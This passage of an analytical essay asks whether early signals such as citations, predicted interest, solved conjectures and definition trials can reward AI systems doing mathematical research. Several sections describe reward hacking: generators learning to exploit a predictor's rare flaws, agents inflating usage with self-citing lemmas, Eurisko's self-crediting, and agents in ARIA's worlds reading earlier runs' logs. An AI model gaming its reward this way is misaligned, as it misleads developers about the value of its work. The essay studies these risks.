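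Hilbert's successes are also hard to count as predictions, because his list helped to bring them about. Solving even part of a problem brought prestige, which drew talented people to work on the list. Opinions differ on how strong this effect was. *The Sayings of the Fathers*, a book review, quotes Michael Atiyah's view that Hilbert's own work had much more influence than the list, and V. I. Arnold's that the influence of Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl was much deeper. If they are right, the list did less to bring about its own successes, but more of the century's important mathematics also came from elsewhere.

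There is no fair comparison group either. In his introduction, Hilbert discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem, which concerns the motion of three objects under gravity. He left both off the numbered list, but both had already been fruitful by then. To measure his foresight, we would need many comparable problems that he considered and rejected, as well as other people's forgotten forecasts. His list does suggest that an expert can extend existing lines of research much better than he can foresee new frameworks. Gangloff's results for theorems and definitions suggest the same.

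### What people and models find interesting

A mathematician like Hilbert cannot rate every idea during training, so researchers have asked whether language models can imitate human judgement. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues recruited 63 people online with college-level experience of mathematics. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, and twelve language models rated the same problems. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from school contests.

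The models' average ratings agreed fairly well with people's. The squared correlation, the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

The agreement was more superficial than these figures suggest. People's ratings of a given problem varied much more than most models' ratings, although pooling several models reduced the difference. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad what generally makes a problem interesting. Their answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts. People also distinguished interest from difficulty. The average squared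 correlation between the two was 0.47 for people and about 0.9 or higher for models trained to reason at length. A reward based on such a model's ratings could therefore favour problems that are merely hard.

Models did worst at judging problems that models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and asked 30 people to rate the rest. People found many of them interesting, but the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ones, which could have been chance. Models that agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than others at judging these. This is a serious concern for training, where the judge would score only machine-made ideas. Gangloff's judge also did poorly when a model had written the alternatives.

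The online comparison used only 18 human-written problems, and the second comparison, with the Olympiad contestants, also used contest problems. The models tested are now old. Evidence from research ideas is also modest. Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o predicted which ideas experts found interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67. Interest is only a person's first reaction, and a model that imitated expert opinion perfectly would also reproduce the experts' mistakes.

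### What is left of premise 3

These studies refute premise 3 if it means that early signals contain no useful information about later recognition. Features known in advance and trained judges can help a curator decide which theorems to look at, and often identify papers that will soon be popular. It is less clear whether they predict "well enough" for training, especially when valuable ideas are rare.

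Suppose 100 of 10,000 new definitions will prove fruitful. A simple filter with an AUROC of 0.6 might pass 60 of the fruitful definitions and 3,960 of the others, which raises the fruitful share from 1% to only 1.5%. A filter with an AUROC of 0.83 might pass 83 fruitful definitions and 1,683 others, for a share of 4.7%. Either filter could save an editor time, but if a training run used either as its only reward, most of the definitions it reinforced would not prove fruitful.

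There is much less evidence on whether fruitfulness over decades can be predicted. Recent papers are too new for their long-term value to be clear, and modern language models have been trained on texts that show which older ideas succeeded. A developer could avoid both problems by training a model only on texts from before, say, 1950, and asking it to rank the definitions of that time, including the forgotten ones. Neither Gangloff nor Tong and colleagues did this.

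The result of such a test is hard to guess. Gauss recognised the quality of Bolyai's geometry almost at once, but nobody in 1945 could have known how programming languages would use categories. It seems reasonable to accept premise 3 provisionally for definitions, because even a two-year forecast based on form alone has failed so far. Whether the premise holds for theorems remains an open question.

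Better scores on the existing tests would not necessarily show that later value can be predicted, because curated lists and early citations both favour the existing canon. A theorem usually joins a list because people already teach it, and a paper attracts citations within months because many people already work on its topic. Gangloff warns that curators and reviewers may be more conservative than the wider community, and that Mathlib mostly covers undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics. In about 70% of Gangloff's comparisons, the listed theorem's statement was more predictable to a general language model than the unlisted theorem's, partly because famous statements appear often in the model's training data. The fitted weights are not purely conservative, since they raise a theorem's score somewhat for being unlike earlier theorems.

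Still, a predictor trained on such labels could easily learn to mark down an idea for being unfamiliar. One trained on the accepted geometry of 1830 would probably have given Lobachevsky's work a low score.

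## What happens when a predictor of value becomes the reward

A predictor that ranks existing papers well may still make a poor reward, because training changes which papers get written. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that a signal stops predicting later value once a system optimises for it. Statisticians have long studied a related problem, because doctors and policymakers also have to act on early measurements before the outcome they care about arrives.

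### Surrogates in medicine and economics

A cancer trial that waited for survival figures could take many years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a condition for using such a surrogate. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, those who had the treatment and those who did not must have the same chances of each outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the condition is

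P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart fails Prentice's condition, because a treated patient with a small tumour is worse off than an untreated patient with a tumour of the same size. For mathematical ideas, the treatment is training a system on a score. The condition then requires an idea from the trained system to be as likely to prove fruitful as any other idea with the same score.

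One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction of the late outcome, using older data in which that outcome is already known. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.25 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

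This works if the experiment compares similar groups, Prentice's condition holds, and the link between early measurements and the late outcome still holds in the new setting. Athey and colleagues call the last assumption comparability. They point out that such data cannot test Prentice's condition, because nobody has yet seen the late outcomes of the people in the experiment.

"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. The test leaves out the long-term outcomes for Riverside and, for the other three places, the record of who received the training. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data came close to the programme's true long-term effect in Riverside. For average employment, the index estimate had a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate.

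The index did somewhat less well on nine long-running trials in development economics. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They found no sign that this bias was smaller when the index predicted outcomes more accurately in the older data. If the same is true of mathematics, a citation judge's high accuracy on existing papers is little evidence of how it would perform as a reward.

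These results show that an early measure can still predict later outcomes when someone introduces a new programme, but nobody had searched through a million training programmes for the one with the highest index.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with good outcomes and still make the outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose that 20% of new ideas attract many early citations, and that 30% of those prove fruitful, against 10% of the rest. A developer trains a generator to propose ideas that will be cited early. The generator learns to choose busy topics, and 80% of its ideas now attract many citations. If the old link still held, the fruitful share would almost double. But many of the new citations come from the topic and not from the merits of the idea, so the link weakens:

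| | Ideas with many early citations | Fruitful among those | Fruitful among the rest | Fruitful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Forecast from the old link | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| After training | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Well-cited ideas are still better than the others after training, so the score would appear to work on a quick check. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate readings must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated cases must do at least as well as untreated ones with the same reading. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, which a developer could check only once the long-term outcomes were known.

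The danger would remain even if the correlation in the old data were stronger, a point made in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). Prentice's condition is not enough by itself either. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), we also need a guarantee that the outcome moves in one direction as the surrogate rises. For example, if moderately difficult conjectures were the most fruitful, rewarding difficulty could push a system past that range, even if fruitfulness depended only on difficulty.

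### The best of a million candidates

A weak predictor also becomes much less useful when a system selects only the very highest scores, even if the link between score and value never changes. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.3 with eventual value, and the two follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve). If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected value of an idea is 0.3 times its score.

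The best-scoring of a million candidates will have a score of about 4.9, but its expected true value is only 0.3 × 4.9, or about 1.5. A candidate can score highly because it is valuable or because the score overestimates its value. With a predictor this weak, error accounts for about nine-tenths of the winner's lead. Someone who could measure true value directly would do as well by picking the best of only nine candidates.

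Still, an idea 1.5 standard deviations above average is better than about 93% of the candidates, which is a good result for a score that is easy to obtain. Ideas with higher scores are also better on average, even at the top of the list. Premise 4 is false under these assumptions.

The result depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 10,000 happens to trigger a flaw in the predictor and gets a score of 10, whatever its value. This hardly shows in ordinary tests. The correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.298, and a test set of 1,000 ideas has a 90% chance of containing no such candidate. But a million candidates will include about a hundred of them, and every one will outscore all the ordinary candidates. The winner will then be no better than an idea picked at random. The expected value of the winner depends on how many candidates the system chooses from:

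| Candidates | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed errors, selecting from more candidates always helps, though each further gain requires many more of them. Selection with the flaw helps up to about a thousand candidates and then does harm. Any error distribution with heavy tails, where very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, can have a similar effect.

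So far the pool of candidates has stayed the same. Training makes the problem worse because the generator learns to produce more of whatever scored well. If one idea in 10,000 triggered a flaw in the predictor by accident, the generator can learn to trigger it routinely. If triggering the flaw also makes ideas less valuable, for example by favoring fashionable topics over useful ones, the average idea becomes worse than it was before training.

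Tao connects this to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He says the goals of mathematics used to advance together. Work on a hard problem tended to produce a technique, a community, trained students and eventually a textbook, so progress on one goal could indicate progress on the rest. Optimising heavily for one or two of the goals can advance those without advancing the others.

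### Solved conjectures as evidence of new ideas

This has arguably already happened to the signal mathematicians trusted most, the solution of a famous conjecture. In April 2026 Bessis argued that AI had broken the link between solving conjectures and producing new ideas, and that problem solving was "only ever a proxy" for what mathematicians care about.

His explanation rests on what he calls the Overhang, the value still to be gained by connecting existing results. One mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. Professional mathematicians read perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, so they miss most of these connections. A language model can train on nearly all of the papers, so it can solve some problems without anyone inventing a new concept. In the statisticians' terms,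 comparability fails because the link between solutions and new ideas was observed in human solvers and need not hold for a solver with different strengths.

Bessis also imagined an AI company spending billions on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof that nobody could understand, though he did not expect exactly that. The actual proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

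Rewarding the proxy can also discourage the work it used to stand for. Bessis describes how the company Math Inc produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Contributors to Mathlib had been working on this for years and wanted general definitions that later projects could reuse. Math Inc's 200,000 lines contained no such definitions, but the company got the credit for being first, which left little credit for anyone who might clean up the code.

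Tao went further in his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on October 9, 2026. According to The Indian Express, he said that blindly optimising only for solutions has become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and a machine that reaches the solution quickly may cut that exploration short. Kummer's ideal numbers support his view, since they came out of failed attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem.

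In a September post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao had also warned that people are using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions secret. The incentive he describes is real, though nobody has measured how much mathematics is losing because of it.

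One could reply that AI proofs can contain new ideas too. Jonathan Keating's description of the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that it combines known parts into a new construction. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that solving open problems already takes creativity, and that there is no reason why AI should not go on to create new fields. Tsimerman predicted in his Fields Medal lecture in July that AI would propose insightful definitions within a few years, Plus Magazine reported.

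Others are unconvinced. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* said that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. That essay predates the autumn results, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) accepts that many of the new proofs are correct and still denies that they alone justify Tsimerman's prediction.

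Keating's example doesn't really contradict Bessis, who expects connections between existing results to lead to great discoveries, and thinks that whoever makes one usually adds new concepts and problems along the way. More importantly, solving a problem can stop being a reliable sign of a new idea even if many AI proofs contain one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's October release covers 372 families of results. Suppose 30% of them contain a new idea. A reward for solving problems would treat those 110 or so the same as the other 260, and someone would have to read them all to tell them apart, which was unnecessary when nearly every solution contained a new idea.

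One could try to repair the signal by requiring more of a solution. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a certified answer does not really solve a problem until there is a proof people can understand and use. This requirement would restore some of what solving a problem used to mean, but a proof checker cannot score whether people can understand and use a proof.

### Scientific Thinker

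Tong and colleagues have run the most direct experiment on using a predictor of impact as the reward. They trained an idea generator called Scientific Thinker with one of their citation judges.

The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge then compares every pair of ideas in the group. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

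reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

A group of eight ideas has 28 pairwise comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always one half, so eight poor ideas get the same total reward as eight excellent ones, and the generator learns only which of its own ideas the judge prefers.

Tong and colleagues trained two sizes of generator on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. To test them, they had the trained and untrained versions each propose an idea for the same paper. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea had the higher potential impact. The larger generator's results were:

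| Judge used in training | Wins on papers from January–July 2025 | Wins on papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A score of 50% would mean no improvement. Citation training helped, but most of the improvement came without it. Rewarding the generator for output that a small, general-purpose language model rated highly raised its score on the earlier papers by 23 points, and the citation data added another 8.5.

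The three voting models played no part in the training, so the experiment gives some evidence against the crudest failure, in which a generator learns tricks that work on only one judge. However, language models may share weaknesses. Mishra and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting how interesting people will find problems written by models, which is a reason for caution.

The judge's accuracy also may not carry over to generated abstracts, because it learned from the abstracts of finished papers, whose authors usually had to obtain a result before they could announce it. The generator writes abstracts for work that nobody has done, so it can promise impressive results without having to obtain them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out, and suggest doing this for some of them. A good test would choose ideas at random from the trained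 and untrained generators and hide their origin from the researchers who work on them. Until that is done, the results show that training produced ideas that language models prefer, but not that the ideas would have more impact.

### Two feedback loops

An agent can raise its reward without exploiting errors in the predictor if it can change what the predictor measures. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for how often its definitions are used, and the agent also adds proofs to the library. The agent can raise usage by a thousand by writing a thousand small lemmas that mention its own definition. A compression score has the same weakness. An agent could write out the long description of a prime 20 times, then earn a high score by introducing the word "prime" to replace it.

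The self-crediting heuristic in Lenat's Eurisko was an early case of the same problem. Discounting an agent's use of its own definitions only partly helps. At a weight of 0.05, a thousand such uses still count as much as 50 by other people, and copies of the agent could use one another's definitions at full weight. The problem may also be harder to spot than a thousand pointless lemmas, since training could strengthen a habit of using the agent's own definition wherever an existing one would work just as well.

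The other feedback loop arises when readers use the predictor to choose what to cite. Suppose two papers are equally good and a predictor of citations ranks A slightly above B. A hundred authors each cite one of them. Half follow the ranking, and the other half split evenly, so A gets 75 citations and B gets 25. A new predictor trained on these counts will predict three times as many citations for papers like A as for papers like B. Its measured accuracy will go up, which may persuade more authors to rely on it. AI agents that all searched the literature with the same predictor would strengthen the effect.

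A's higher ranking may turn out to be correct. Like the problems on Hilbert's list, A may attract talented people and lead to real advances, and so turn out more fruitful than B. But B might have led to just as much with the same attention, and the citation record cannot show whether it would have. Finding out would require giving a random sample of papers the same prominence regardless of their scores.

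### How much optimisation a score can bear

Premise 4 is too strong as a general law. The surrogate index gave a good estimate for a programme outside the data used to build it, and a score with well-behaved errors keeps helping however many candidates a system picks from. Even the flawed score in the example is safe for choosing the best of ten ideas, because there is only a 0.1% chance that at least one of them triggers the flaw.

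The premise is much more convincing for a capable system that trains for a long time with usage, predicted citations or solved conjectures as its main reward. Such a system produces enough candidates to find rare errors in the reward and learns to repeat them. If the reward is usage, the system can also raise the count directly. No experiment has yet shown this process causing a measured loss of mathematical value, but the burden of proof should be on anyone who expects one of these signals to keep predicting value under such training.

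The delay makes the danger harder to manage than elsewhere. A company that optimises for clicks can discover within a year or two that its customers are leaving, and change course. In the example, a developer using the flawed score should stop at about a thousand candidates, but the score keeps rising well past that point. The developer could detect the mistake only from the true value of the ideas, which might take decades to show.

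## Shortening the delay by automating the follow-up work

Premise 5, that nobody can shorten the delay, seemed safe to assume when people did all the follow-up work. Machine mathematicians work much faster, so they might find out in weeks what an idea is good for. How much time they could save depends on what caused the delay in the past.

### Four parts of the delay

The time between an idea and clear evidence of its value has roughly four parts:

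delay = time until others notice + labour to develop the idea + wait for other ideas it needs + wait for an application

The parts of the delay overlap in practice, but one often dominates. Riemann's lecture on curved spaces went unpublished for fourteen years, so few people could notice it. Labour held up Bessis's preprint, which needed hundreds of pages of routine groundwork. Category theory had to wait for the concept of adjoint functors, and quaternions had to wait for computer graphics.

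Language models could nearly eliminate the delay between an idea's publication and its first reading, because they can go through every new paper on the day it appears, including one in Russian in a Kazan journal. But someone still has to decide which of the many thousands of definitions in those papers deserve the computing time needed to develop them.

There is very good evidence from 2026 that machines can reduce the labour. Gangloff notes that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, largely autonomously, in eleven days. Barkeshli and colleagues describe First Proof, a set of ten research problems that experts had encountered in their own work and withheld from publication. AI systems solved most of them within a week of release.

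Neither result is evidence about the other parts of the delay. Mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so all the ideas were available before the eleven days began. The First Proof problems came from experts who had already found the right questions and the language to state them. As Gangloff says of such achievements, the systems worked towards a fixed objective within a largely fixed set of concepts.

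It is harder to judge how much automation would shorten the wait for other ideas. An example of adjoint functors was already in print in 1945, so a fast machine might have found the general concept in much less than thirteen years. Other ideas depend on several more, each with its own delay. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) tests a related skill on 2,000 scientific and technical advances from 2021 to 2025. A model reads a description of an advance and ranks earlier contributions by how likely the advance was to need them. Models did only slightly better on papers from before their training data ended, so memory explains little of their performance. However, the models were given a description of the finished advance, which someone waiting for a missing idea doesn't have.

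Speeding up some parts of the delay does not shorten the others. Suppose a 50-year delay consists of 10 years before people notice the discovery, 20 of labour, 10 of waiting for other ideas and 10 of waiting for an application. Making the first two parts a hundred times faster cuts them from 30 years to about four months, but the total delay is still just over 20 years.

### Trying out a definition

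Mathematicians seem to value definitions for their use, so Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent keep a new definition provisionally, state and prove results with it, and then judge it by that use. To turn this into a reward, a developer needs a comparison. Two groups of agents start with the same library L and the same computing budget B for each attempt, and try problems drawn from the same collection P. Only one group has the new definition d. If each group makes n attempts, and s₁ succeed with the definition and s₀ without it, the estimated benefit is

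Δ(d) = s₁/n − s₀/n

and the agent that proposed d receives Δ(d) as its reward.

A developer can run agents without the definition d, so this measures counterfactual credit by experiment. If somebody else chooses the problems, the agent also can't raise its score by mentioning its own definition in pointless lemmas, as it could if the score counted uses.

The estimate applies only to the chosen L, P and B. If the library already contains an equivalent definition, the estimated benefit will correctly be close to zero. The choice of budget is more likely to mislead. A good definition would score zero if the budget were so large that both groups solved everything, or so small that neither solved anything.

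Detecting a modest benefit takes many attempts. Let p₀ and p₁ be the true success rates without and with the definition. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (power). For these, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

attempts. If the definition raises the success rate from 10% to 12%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800. The number falls quickly for larger effects:

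| Success rate without the definition | Success rate with it | Attempts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

A trial in the second row takes about 7,700 attempts in total to test one definition on one set of problems. That is practical for a few promising definitions, but testing 10,000 definitions would take 77 million attempts, or about half that if they all shared one comparison group.

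Suppose 100 of the 10,000 definitions raise the success rate from 10% to 12% and the rest do nothing. The trials would find about 80 of the useful ones. About 250 useless ones would also pass by luck, so roughly a quarter of those that pass would be useful. Repeating the trial on these 330 would take another 2.5 million attempts and leave about 64 useful definitions and 6 useless ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the definitions that passed the filter with an AUROC of 0.83 were useful. Trials would be a much more accurate signal than that filter if helping agents with the trial problems were the same as being fruitful.

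These figures assume that agents can use a definition straight away. Categories became much more powerful once mathematicians had built a theory around them, so a fair trial would let both groups develop their libraries for a while before the test. Every attempt in a group would then rely on the same library, so one lucky lemma could raise the whole group's success rate. The developer would therefore have to repeat the library-building as well as the attempts. If success rates varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 3 points, finding a 2-point benefit would take about 35 separately built libraries in each group, however many problems the agents tried with each library.

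### A society of machine mathematicians

Barkeshli and colleagues go further and imagine an AI "mathematical society" whose agents pose their own problems, prove theorems, and record and perhaps rank the most useful concepts. The society could run without human help while people studied its progress. One of their criteria for an automated discoverer is that it should work in this kind of closed loop, adding its discoveries to what it knows and making new ones in every round, for as long as it runs.

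Unlike archives, a society like this could give a developer many complete histories, one from each run, including the definitions that led nowhere. These histories could help with temporal credit assignment. A definition from the third round might prove useful by the three-hundredth, and a value function could learn from the whole sequence.

Existing systems are far from this. Barkeshli and colleagues had three AI models rate several discovery programs against criteria the group had set. Graffiti, which proposed inequalities about graphs, failed the closed-loop test in all three ratings. Minimo, which poses and solves its own problems, met it only partly in two of the three.

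An endless supply of discoveries is also easy to fake, because a society of agents that proved facts about longer and longer products would never run out of new theorems. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore want independent checks. They suggest, among other things, using a large class of problems with a simple description, such as Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. The agents receive random equations and must either find the solutions or give good reason to think that finding them is intrinsically hard. The agents can keep finding better methods for this same task.

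Such a task would reward some important concepts. The equation x² − 3y² = 2 has no whole-number solutions, because x² would have to leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and squares leave only 0 or 1. An agent that developed the idea of a square modulo a prime could show that infinitely many similar equations have no solutions, so the Legendre symbol, which records whether a number is a square modulo a prime, would probably score well in a trial.

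Hyperbolic geometry would probably have scored nothing on the same task in 1830. It eventually helped number theorists, through the functions whose symmetries Poincaré studied, but only after decades of other work. Whoever picks the trial problems therefore largely decides what counts as useful. Using many kinds of problem would help, and so would letting agents add their own, although the society would then judge definitions partly by its own taste.

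That taste may not match ours. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful, and wonder whether machines will develop "alien forms of mathematics". A definition that raises a prover's success rate may be of no use to people, like the single-equation definition of a group. They write that we ultimately care about whether a discovery helps or interests humans, and propose measuring this by tracking how much people later use it. That check is sensible, but it would bring back much of the delay that the society was supposed to remove.

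Another worry is that mathematics might develop differently each time. Barkeshli and colleagues compare it to biological evolution, in which chance events matter. They imagine two isolated groups of mathematicians, each with an oracle that can answer hard mathematical questions, and ask whether the groups would end up with similar mathematics or diverge indefinitely, which nobody knows.

This worry seems less damaging than the others, because expected fruitfulness is an average over possible futures. If a definition becomes central in 3 runs out of 20, the developer can estimate its chance of success at 15%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. History gives only one run and no estimate of the chance. But 20 societies built from the same language model may share the same habits, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

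### Backtests on the past

A developer could check simulated follow-up work against real history. The agents would get the mathematics of 1945, including the new definition of a category and other definitions from that time that were later forgotten, and the developer would see which definitions the agents built on. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly suggest training a language model only on mathematics up to some date and comparing its discoveries with the ones people made.

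Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the best-known proposal of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis means this as a test for artificial general intelligence, but passing it would also show that a machine can find an application for existing mathematics.

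A test with a 1911 cutoff would cover only the last few years of the delay, however. By then, Riemann's lecture had been in print for over forty years, the methods of calculation that Einstein needed were available, and Einstein had published his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A cutoff of 1850 would make the test much harder.

A modern model can't take such a test, because it has read about the result. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to forget does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. Hiding the names does not work much better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test, using three historical episodes and two invented ones, in which a model had to pick which of two competing accounts reinterpreted the existing theory. The model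 was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names disguised, where chance was 50%. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory.

Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller one called TypewriterLM, and compared several such models on multiple-choice questions from school science. Guessing scores about 25%:

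| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which is unfair to the older models. Even so, a model that barely beats guessing on the harder ones will not discover general relativity. The most interesting result so far is in programming. Given a few examples of code in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its training text ends, Talkie could write very simple programs. When shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say that all the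 correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

Poor data hold these models back. For the same amount of computing, training on text that software has extracted from scanned pages gives only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, because the software makes so many errors. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Formulas are presumably harder to scan than prose. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 70 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens. Both corpora are also mainly in English, whereas Riemann and Einstein wrote in German. If one of these models failed the 1911 test today, we would therefore learn little about whether machines can make such discoveries.

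It is also hard to be sure that no modern text has slipped in. An old book may have a new introduction, or a modern document may have the wrong date. Despite its filters, Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. A single later preface to Riemann's lecture could spoil a backtest if it mentioned Einstein.

The usual check is to measure a model's surprise at descriptions of events, meaning how improbable the text is under the model. For both Talkie and TypewriterLM, surprise rises for events after the cutoff. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that surprise at later years also rose for other models of older text whose training did not stop in 1840. One of these was trained on a collection that contained the test work itself. A rise therefore doesn't prove that the training data is free of text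 from after the cutoff.

Starting from formal axioms would avoid most of these problems. Minimo starts this way, so its training includes nothing about later history. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a more ambitious "MathZero", which would start with only the foundations of mathematics and try to rediscover the rest. Its designers would still choose the foundations with hindsight, but that choice would reveal much less than a library of modern textbooks.

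Developers can also ask current models to forecast advances made after their training cutoffs. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that the models were substantially overconfident and tended to predict advances later than they happened. Giving them more background from before the cutoff helped, but the forecasts were still unreliable. These tests avoid hindsight, but they cover months or a few years rather than decades.

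### Needs that arise outside mathematics

A society that does only mathematics would never need a theory of gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity to argue that language models cannot invent new premises when data are scarce. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* argues that AI systems learn from errors in their predictions, and that in Einstein's time there were hardly any to learn from. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and its one known failure was a small shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers blamed the shift on an undiscovered planet, and a system trained to reduce errors would have done the same. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have come up with those assumptions.

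Physicists had another reason to look for a new theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that searched for conflicts between theories could have found this one without new data, so Zahavy's example doesn't show that a machine could never have found the problem. But the conflict was between two theories of physics, so more work on Riemann's geometry alone would not have revealed it.

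Developers can give agents problems from outside mathematics, as Barkeshli and colleagues propose. Simulated worlds are one source of such problems. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tests agents in worlds whose rules they must work out by experiment. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead, so developers need to keep the answers out of reach here too. A society of mathematical agents with access to thousands of such worlds could apply its geometry to problems it hadn't invented itself.

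Simulated worlds contain only the needs their designers think of. In 1854, someone following up Riemann's suggestion that forces could shape space might have simulated a few curved worlds, but nobody would have simulated a demand for smooth rotations in computer animation. Faster science and engineering could bring real applications sooner, but those applications would still depend on experiments, products and people who want them.

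Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim. Machines can already do in days some work that used to take years, and they could probably find some of the missing ideas sooner. If a definition helps with problems people can already state, a trial could produce useful evidence within weeks. The premise still holds when the value depends on physics or technology nobody has yet imagined, as in some of the most famous cases of delay.

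Trial results are also near-term signals, so premises 3 and 4 apply to them. No backtest has yet shown that the definitions that help agents in a trial are the ones mathematicians come to depend on. An agent rewarded for trial results would also learn to write definitions that suit the trial problems.

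## Ways to reward open-ended research under the delay

When trials cannot show an idea's value, research funders have to wait for that value, bet on it, or reward something else available now. Mathematicians, charities and AI researchers have tried versions of all three.

### Late prizes

The simplest way to reward research whose value emerges late is to pay for it once that value is clear. In 1983, Gerd Faltings proved the Mordell conjecture, which says that a wide class of equations has only finitely many solutions in fractions. He received a Fields Medal in 1986 and the Abel Prize in 2026, 43 years after the proof.

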